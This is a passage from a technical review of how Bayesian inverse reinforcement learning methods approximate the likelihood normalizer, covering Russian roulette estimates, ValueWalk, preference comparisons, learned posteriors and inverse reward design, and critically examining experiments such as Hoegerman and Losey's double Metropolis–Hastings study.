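Statisticians have another exact method, which works with estimates of Z(θ) but removes their bias. A Metropolis–Hastings chain remains exact if it replaces the likelihood with a positive, unbiased estimate and keeps that estimate until it accepts a new proposal. An unbiased estimate of Z(θ) is easy to obtain, but its reciprocal is biased, as Jensen's inequality showed for Z_mean. Haran and colleagues describe how Lyne and colleagues (2015) corrected this with "Russian roulette" estimates, which start from a geometric series:

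1/Z = (1/c) × (1 + (1 − Z/c) + (1 − Z/c)² + …)

where c is a rough guess at Z. The series converges if Z lies between 0 and 2c. The program replaces each factor with an independent estimate, stops after a random number of terms, and divides each term by the probability of getting that far, so that the average is right. One value of 1/Z therefore takes several separate estimates of Z, and K demonstrations need K such values. The result can also be negative when some estimates exceed c, and a negative number cannot serve as a probability.

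Pseudolikelihood, an older technique, replaces the large normalizer with many small ones. It multiplies the probabilities of each variable given all the others. For a seven-joint arm over 20 timesteps, that means 140 one-dimensional integrals. With ten grid points each, they would take 1,400 evaluations, compared with 10¹⁴⁰ for the full grid. But each factor only measures whether changing one joint angle at one instant would have improved the motion. Haran and colleagues warn that the approximation is often poor when the variables depend on one another even moderately strongly, and in a smooth robot motion each position nearly determines the next.

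### Likelihoods for single actions

Ramachandran and Amir's model avoids the trajectory normalizer by summing only over the actions available at each moment, such as the four moves of a robot on a grid. But the sum contains the optimal action values Q*, and finding them requires solving a planning problem for each reward.

For example, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer how many experts produced a pool of demonstrations, along with each expert's reward. Their grid has 100 squares and four actions, and every call to the planner makes 100 passes over all 400 action values. A complete run took 134 seconds on one processor. Planning this way is practical for 100 squares, but not for the 10¹⁴ states of a coarsely divided robot arm.

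Summing over actions also changes the model of the person. On a task with deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps, the action probabilities from the first section's recursion multiply to exp(βR(ξ,θ))/Z(θ). That recursion sums over all later choices, whereas Q* counts only the best ones. A model based on Q* therefore describes someone who may err now but values each action as if all later ones would be optimal.

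Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoid repeated planning by reversing the calculation. Finding Q* from a reward takes many passes, but finding the reward from Q* takes one:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state)

ValueWalk, a method from Bajgar and colleagues, proposes action values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and derives the rewards to evaluate the prior. For example, if Q* is 10 for an action, the best value in the next state is 8 and γ is 0.9, the action's reward must be 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Equal volumes of action values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards, so the prior needs a correction factor, a determinant. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because every operation is differentiable, the sampler can also use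 gradients to make long moves that it will probably accept.

ValueWalk has to sample one number for every state and action, or one per state if the reward depends only on the state. On Katupilla and Lakshminath's grid that means 100 numbers, whereas a reward linear in their features has 16 weights. Most sets of 100 values don't correspond to any linear reward, so ValueWalk loses the simple description that makes θ easy to interpret. In continuous spaces it also has to approximate the expected next value. If the robot has only recorded trajectories and no simulator, ValueWalk uses the single observed next state, which Bajgar and colleagues call a crude approximation.

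*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) replaces the chain with variational inference, which fits a distribution from a convenient family to the posterior. A neural network outputs a Gaussian distribution over action values. The method is much faster than sampling and can learn from raw images, but it involves several approximations. For example, it treats the maximum of several Gaussian variables as Gaussian, although the true distribution is not.

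The sum over actions also no longer has a closed form when the action values are uncertain, so the method uses a formula that moves the actions' probabilities closer together as uncertainty grows. If β is 5 and one of two actions is better by 1 on average, the formula gives the better action a probability of 99.3 per cent when the difference is certain and 84.6 per cent when it has a standard deviation of 1.

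The training objective is another source of error. Standard variational inference averages the log probability of each observed action over rewards, but this method takes the log of the average probability. The two objectives can have different optima even when the approximating distribution can take any form. Suppose two rewards have equal priors, and the observed action is certain under the first and impossible under the second. Bayes' theorem rules out the second reward, but this method's objective is highest when the second reward has a probability of about 22 per cent.

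All of these methods need a short list of actions. When actions are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral again, but over seven joint velocities instead of 140 variables. Hoegerman and Losey note that double Metropolis–Hastings also applies here, with Q* in place of R. Each observed action then needs its own auxiliary action.

### Comparisons

The designer can also collect data for which the normalizer is short. If a robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set has two members and the noisily rational model becomes

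P(A chosen over B|θ) = exp(βR(A,θ)) / (exp(βR(A,θ)) + exp(βR(B,θ)))

With M options, the sum has M terms, so the robot can compute it exactly for any reward function, including a neural network, without a planner or samples. The designer also knows the choice set, because the robot displayed it.

Preference learning for language models benefits in the same way. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, and no program could add up their scores. But when a person compares two responses to the same prompt, the training objective depends only on the scores of those two.

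A comparison can give the robot less information than a demonstration. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, and how much the robot learns depends on the pair. In the example with nine trajectories, demonstrating the low path far from the obstacle made the correct weights 2.6 times as probable as the table-based wrong ones. If the robot instead asks the person to choose between that path and a high one at the same distance from the obstacle, choosing the low path gives a ratio of 2.8, slightly better than the demonstration. If the alternative is high and also close to the obstacle, the ratio is only 1.3, because both sets of weights favour the low path. The robot therefore has to find informative questions and generate good trajectories to ask about, whereas a demonstration supplies a good trajectory.

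*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and Gkoulta, 2026) combines comparisons with demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the robot. It trains a neural network to produce a distribution over rewards from all four kinds of feedback together. The network speeds up repeated inference, but each kind of feedback has its own explicit likelihood, and the one for demonstrations still contains the normalizer.

### Learning the posterior from simulations

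Training a network on simulated people avoids evaluating the likelihood and its normalizer Z(θ). The program draws many rewards θ from the prior, simulates behaviour ξ under each, and trains the network to predict the reward from the behaviour. If q(θ|ξ) is the network's output, the average of −log q(θ|ξ) over the simulations is lowest when q equals the posterior P(θ|ξ).

Counting simulated people also works in the cup example. If we simulate 10,000 people at β = 1, half of whom want the cup horizontal and half upright, about 1,106 of the first group and 67 of the second will hold it within 0.05 radians of horizontal. Of the people who hold it that way, 94.3 per cent want it horizontal, close to the exact belief of 95.0 per cent for a perfectly horizontal cup. Statisticians call this kind of matching approximate Bayesian computation. It becomes impractical for long trajectories because almost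 no simulation comes close to the demonstration, so a network has to generalize from simulations that are only loosely similar.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, use a learned posterior for tasks in which the reward depends on reaching a goal. They chose this approach because the normalizer for each goal is hard to estimate but too important to leave out. Before seeing any demonstration, the agent practises reaching a wide range of goals. The method also trains a network that takes a trajectory and returns a distribution over goals. After one demonstration, the agent infers the goal and heads for it without further training.

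The normalizer accounts for the other routes a person could have taken. Suppose a building has ten equally long routes, eight of which pass through the lobby and one through the storeroom, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The person takes the storeroom route, which also passes through the lobby. If the robot ignores the normalizer, both goals explain this route equally well. At β = 1, the normalizers are 8e + 2 ≈ 23.7 for the lobby and e + 9 ≈ 11.7 for the storeroom, so the storeroom has a probability of 67 per cent. It is the more likely goal because someone heading for the lobby could have taken seven other routes. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which matches the states a demonstrator visits without accounting for such alternatives, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing.

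The method covers only rewards that a single goal state can express, unless the designer adds more information to the state. The network treats the components of the goal as independent, so if a demonstration fits either the near-left or the far-right corner of a room, it must also give some probability to the other two corners.

Learned posteriors depend on the simulations used to train them. If the simulated people follow a policy that only approximates the noisily rational model, the network learns the posterior for that policy instead. The network may also be unreliable for a demonstration unlike any in its training data, and longer training on the same simulations may not fix this. Changing β, the prior or the layout of the room generally requires new simulations and retraining, unless the designer varied them during training.

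## Which approximation has been most accurate in experiments?

In the most direct published test, double Metropolis–Hastings recovered rewards more accurately than all three shortcuts, and ignoring the normalizer was the least accurate method. Hoegerman and Losey compared the methods first with simulated people and then with ten real people. Other groups have compared ways of handling the normalizer on different problems, where the differences are often smaller or harder to interpret.

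### Three simulated tasks

In each simulation, a robot arm had to learn how a person trades off two features:

| Task | Features |
|---|---|
| Push | How far the box moves; how far the arm travels |
| Close | The angle of a door; the arm's height above the table |
| Pour | How upright the cup is; how far the arm travels |

For each task, 100 simulated people each had true weights θ drawn at random and gave three independent demonstrations sampled from the noisily rational model. The robot ran Metropolis–Hastings with each way of handling Z and used the mean of the samples as its estimate of θ. The error is the distance between that estimate and the true θ.

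Hoegerman and Losey repeated this at β = 5 and β = 25. In preliminary runs, people below β = 5 behaved almost randomly, and people above β = 25 always chose the best trajectory. (These values aren't comparable with those in the cup example, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.)

Double Metropolis–Hastings had the smallest error and ignoring Z had the largest in every task and at both values of β. In t-tests for Push at β = 5, double Metropolis–Hastings had significantly lower error than each alternative. All four methods learned from the same 100 people, so dividing t by √100 gives its average advantage over an alternative, in standard deviations of the per-person difference in error. If those differences are roughly normal, the share of people for whom double Metropolis–Hastings was more accurate can be calculated from this result.

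| Alternative | t(99) | Average advantage, in standard deviations | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.8 | 0.78 | 78% |
| Z_max | 3.7 | 0.37 | 64% |
| Sampled | 3.0 | 0.30 | 62% |

The advantage over sampling is therefore real but modest. Sampling probably did at least as well for nearly four people in ten. Hoegerman and Losey plot the mean errors without printing them, so the exact size of the gap in θ is hard to state. They also say that the pattern from the cup example, with sampling better at low β and the maximum better at high β, holds in their experiments, but they report no test comparing the two methods.

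### What the simulations measure

The simulated people follow exactly the model the robot assumes, so the exact posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate, provided the robot's prior matches the distribution of true rewards. The simulations are therefore a reasonable test of how closely each method approximates the exact posterior, but not of how well it learns from people who hurry, overlook options or try to teach.

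The way the demonstrations were generated could also favour double Metropolis–Hastings. Exact samples from the noisily rational model are hard to draw in a continuous space, and Hoegerman and Losey do not say how they produced their demonstrations. If they used the same kind of chain that generates the auxiliary trajectories, both sets would lack any behaviour the chain could not reach, and this omission would not make double Metropolis–Hastings less accurate.

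With only two features, a much more accurate benchmark was feasible. A designer could simulate 10,000 trajectories, store their feature totals and evaluate Z on a grid of 10,000 weight vectors. At the speed assumed earlier, the simulations would take 100 seconds and the grid about ten. Comparing every method with that near-exact posterior would separate the approximation error from the error that comes from having only three noisy demonstrations. It would also show whether double Metropolis–Hastings still has an advantage over sampling when the sample is large.

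The error measure covers only the posterior mean, so a robot can be badly overconfident or underconfident without any effect on its score. Suppose the exact posterior for one weight is a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A flattened posterior with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same error, but it makes a weight below 0.4 seven times as probable. This matters for double Metropolis–Hastings, because an inner chain that is too short flattens the posterior in this way. The simulations also used three demonstrations each, so if the code follows the printed rule that reuses one auxiliary trajectory, the winning method was sampling from the wrong posterior.

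Hoegerman and Losey gave the methods equal numbers of iterations, which favors a method that does more work in each one. They do not report how many trajectories the sampling method used or how many inner steps double Metropolis–Hastings took. If double Metropolis–Hastings ran for 10,000 iterations with 100 inner steps each, it would score a million trajectories. With the same budget, the sampling method could store a million trajectories instead of 1,000, which would make its relative error about 32 times smaller. Z_max would not benefit from extra time in the same way.

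Finally, Hoegerman and Losey propose double Metropolis–Hastings, which has settings to tune, and researchers usually tune the method they propose more carefully than the alternatives. Hoegerman and Losey have released their code, so others can check how much tuning affects the results.

### Corrections from ten people

The user study avoids the first of these problems because real people supplied the data. Ten members of the Virginia Tech community, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks. In Push (now with three features), the arm moved a box. In Press (four features), it balanced pressing a button, reaching a goal and avoiding an obstacle. In Reach (three features), it offered the user coffee and then moved away.

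Participants taught three values of θ for each task. They first watched the robot perform the best trajectory for that θ, then corrected its initial motion to match. This gives the experimenters a true θ to compare with, but it means the study partly tests how well people copy a motion. Participants make mistakes because they misremember the trajectory or have difficulty pushing a heavy arm, and the noisily rational model may describe those mistakes poorly. Hoegerman and Losey recorded the corrections and applied the learning algorithms to the recordings, so differences between methods do not come from people behaving differently with each one.

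They measured the error in θ as before, and also the regret, which is the reward lost under the true θ when the robot follows the best trajectory for its estimate. An estimate can be wrong without causing any regret. In the earlier example with nine trajectories, a person who cares equally about low height and distance from the obstacle has weights (−0.71, 0.71). A robot that learned weights close to (−1, 0) would have an error of about 0.76, but it would have no regret because it would choose the same trajectory as it would with the true weights.

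When the robot treated corrections as dependent, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and regret than each of the three shortcuts (p < .001 for each comparison). This is the strongest evidence for the method, because regret reflects how the robot would behave.

Treating corrections as dependent also reduced the error across the four methods, which agrees with Li and colleagues' grocery-bag experiment. Hoegerman and Losey report F(1,29) = 10.1 with p < .001, but that F corresponds to p ≈ .0035, and reaching .001 would take an F of about 13.4. The 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that they counted each of the 30 person-task combinations as a separate subject, although three tasks by the same person are unlikely to be independent. With ten subjects and 9 degrees of freedom, the same F would give p ≈ .011, which is still significant but weaker evidence than the paper reports.

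It is also unclear why dependence should help a robot that ignores the normalizer, Z. Hoegerman and Losey's penalty on the distance between successive trajectories does not involve θ, so it affects the posterior only through Z. Without Z, the versions with and without dependence differ only because the printed sum leaves out the first trajectory's reward. The F-test pools all four methods, so it cannot show which of them benefited.

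### Inferring a reward from the one a designer wrote

Inverse reward design has a normalizer over possible statements instead of possible behaviour. A designer has a true reward θ in mind and writes down a stated reward θ̃ that works well in the training environment. Let Φ̃(θ̃) be the average feature totals of a robot that optimizes θ̃ there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers favour statements that lead to good behaviour:

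P(θ̃|θ) = exp(βθ·Φ̃(θ̃)) / Z̃(θ)

Z̃(θ) = ∫ exp(βθ·Φ̃(θ̃′)) dθ̃′, taken over all rewards the designer could have written

If the robot plans perfectly, this integral includes only behaviour that is optimal for some reward. Of the nine trajectories in the earlier example, only the four at the corners would normally count.

Sample-Z, the first of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' two approximations, draws a finite set of stated rewards, plans for each, and adds up the exponentials. The plans do not depend on θ, so the robot can store them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including θ itself among the stated rewards helped. A robot that optimizes θ earns the highest reward possible under θ, so the extra term is Z_max, and Sample-Z becomes a mixture of the sampled and maximum normalizers.

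The same mixture can help in the cup example. At β = 5, adding the best angle to the two fixed samples moves the switching angle from 30.0 degrees to 15.3, much closer to the exact 18.1. At β = 0.5, it increases the error, moving the angle from 37.3 degrees to 24.7 when the exact value is 34.5. The error at low β shrinks as the sample grows, because the best angle is then only one term among many. But like Z_max, the mixture requires a new plan for every θ.

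Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second approximation, MaxEnt-Z, uses the ordinary normalizer over trajectories and treats the stated reward as β demonstrations. They prove that Z̃ and MaxEnt-Z both have the calibration property described earlier, so shifting all the feature totals by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. This holds for Z̃ because the shift does not change what the robot does for any stated reward. Sample-Z has the property only if the extra term is exp(βθ·Φ̃(θ)). The printed formula omits the exponential, which is probably a misprint.

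"Inverse Reward Design" compared the two approximations in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map was 5 per cent lava. The designer's reward function doesn't account for lava because she doesn't expect any. The outcome was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In the Lavaland experiments, robots that inferred the true reward avoided lava better than a robot that took the stated reward literally. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart, and their discussion does not rank Sample-Z against MaxEnt-Z, so they give no number for how much the choice of normalizer mattered in these experiments.

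Two of the four test conditions could hardly have revealed a difference between the approximations. In one, there is no lava in training, so the lava feature is zero along every training trajectory and its weight drops out of the numerator and every term in either normalizer. Given the other weights, the posterior for the lava weight is therefore the prior, as it would be even if the robot ignored the normalizer. In the other, two sensors agree throughout training but disagree about lava, so the training data constrain only the sum of each pair of sensor weights, and the difference between them keeps its prior. In both conditions, the robot avoids lava mainly because it is uncertain and plans cautiously, judging each step by the worst reward that any of its posterior samples assigns.

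In the other two conditions, which are harder and more informative, the robot sees 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of its terrain type. The training map therefore provides evidence about every weight, and the normalizer can affect them all. The results resembled those of the simpler conditions when the designer's reward was linear in the raw measurements, but every method did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

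The normalizer could also be used in the cautious planning itself. Comparing rewards across posterior samples requires a common zero point. One way to set it is to subtract log Z(θ) from each trajectory's reward, which turns the reward into a log probability. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by assigning zero reward to the average training features.

### Making the designer's choice smaller

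In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each training environment, then combined the rewards by Bayesian inference. They estimated the normalizer by averaging over randomly drawn stated rewards, planning a trajectory for each. Compared with writing one reward for all environments, this took people 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. The sampled normalizer was therefore accurate enough to be useful. But the main comparison changed how people wrote rewards, so the improvement doesn't show how the sampled normalizer compares with other approximations.

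In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses from a short list of rewards, so the normalizer is a short exact sum. The paper gives the example of a flight-booking program whose designer forgot to penalize overnight flights because the best flight in training was a daytime one. Suppose the designer would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, and she chooses between a reward that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an otherwise identical $8 daytime flight. At β = 1, she has a 73 per cent chance of picking the reward that leads to the daytime flight. Someone indifferent to overnight flights would pick it 12 per cent of the time, so her choosing it multiplies the odds that she dislikes them by about six.

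In simulations, random short lists led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Mindermann and colleagues limited this test to 10,000 candidate rewards and computed both normalizers exactly, so the improvement came from better data. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of ten rewards provides at most 3.3 bits of information, however often the robot repeats the question. Comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal their full order, which provides up to 21.8 bits. As in the robot-arm simulations, the simulated designers followed the model that the robot assumed.

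### Predicting real drivers

In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from recorded car trips, not behaviour generated by experimenters, and used it to predict where cars would go next. They compared sampling with optimization, which corresponds closely to comparing the exact normalizer with Z_max.

Their method makes the recorded trajectories more likely by following the same gradient as Ziebart and colleagues, which is the recorded feature totals minus the average totals of trajectories drawn under the current θ. They approximate the draws with Langevin sampling, which starts from a simple trajectory and repeatedly moves the controls towards higher reward while adding random noise. Removing the noise turns sampling into optimization, so the average becomes Φ of the best trajectory and the gradient becomes exactly that of the log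 likelihood under Z_max.

The first dataset contains 44,000 trajectories from a Massachusetts highway, and the second, NGSIM, contains 96,512 from a busier road. The reward is linear in ten features, such as distance from the lane's centre and from the nearest obstacle. The table gives the root-mean-square distance, in metres, between predicted and actual positions.

| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | NGSIM, after 3 s | NGSIM, after 4 s |
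|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, no learning | 1.023 | 3.075 | 4.919 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.987 | 2.801 | 4.530 |
| Optimization with a standard planner (iLQR) | 0.786 | 0.969 | 1.874 |
| Optimization by gradient descent | 0.660 | 1.149 | 2.138 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.637 | 0.880 | 1.860 |

Sampling was the most accurate in every column, but it beat the better optimizer by only 2.3 centimetres in Massachusetts and 1.4 centimetres on NGSIM after four seconds. The two optimizers differed by much more, and neither was better on both datasets, so how well the planner worked mattered more here than whether it sampled or optimized. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network also reduced the Massachusetts error, from 0.637 to 0.572 metres.

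Xu and colleagues say sampling has the advantage because it follows the likelihood more faithfully and because its noise helps the search escape poor local optima. Only the first explanation concerns the normalizer, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The samples are also approximate, since each comes from only 64 steps.

The poor result for the Laplace approximation is more surprising, because Levine and Koltun's version keeps the curvature that Z_max drops. Xu and colleagues reimplemented that version, and in Massachusetts it did worse than assuming constant velocity after one and two seconds. They think the approximation is too inaccurate for such a complicated reward. Measurement error is another possible cause, because the formula uses the reward's slope and curvature at the recorded trajectory, and small errors in a car's measured controls can change both.

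The Laplace method took about one minute per pass through the Massachusetts data, compared with three minutes for sampling. Each method made 40 passes, which took about 40 minutes for Laplace and two hours for sampling. Using eight Langevin steps instead of 64 cut the sampler's time to 40 seconds per pass and raised its error to 0.746 metres, still well below the Laplace method's error. Gradient descent uses the same number of steps as Langevin sampling, so dropping the noise saves almost no time.

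These errors measure prediction accuracy. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the inferred rewards cannot be checked against them. The test also gave every method the future paths of the other cars, which a real vehicle would have to predict. Like most of the sampling methods described earlier, this method returns a single θ, so the results do not show which approximation of the normalizer gives the most accurate posterior.

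A limited search of papers since June 2024 found no experiment that directly compares normalizer approximations. Some newer work improves the search over rewards instead. Metropolis–Hastings rejects most large random jumps, while small ones produce nearly identical samples. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this problem by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampler. Slow exploration is another reason to be cautious about comparisons with a fixed number of iterations, since a chain that has not yet explored the posterior gives a poor estimate of its mean whatever normalizer it uses. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would work with a stored set of sampled trajectories, because the gradient of log Z_mean is β times a weighted average of their feature totals. Double Metropolis–Hastings never computes that gradient, so it cannot switch to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo directly.
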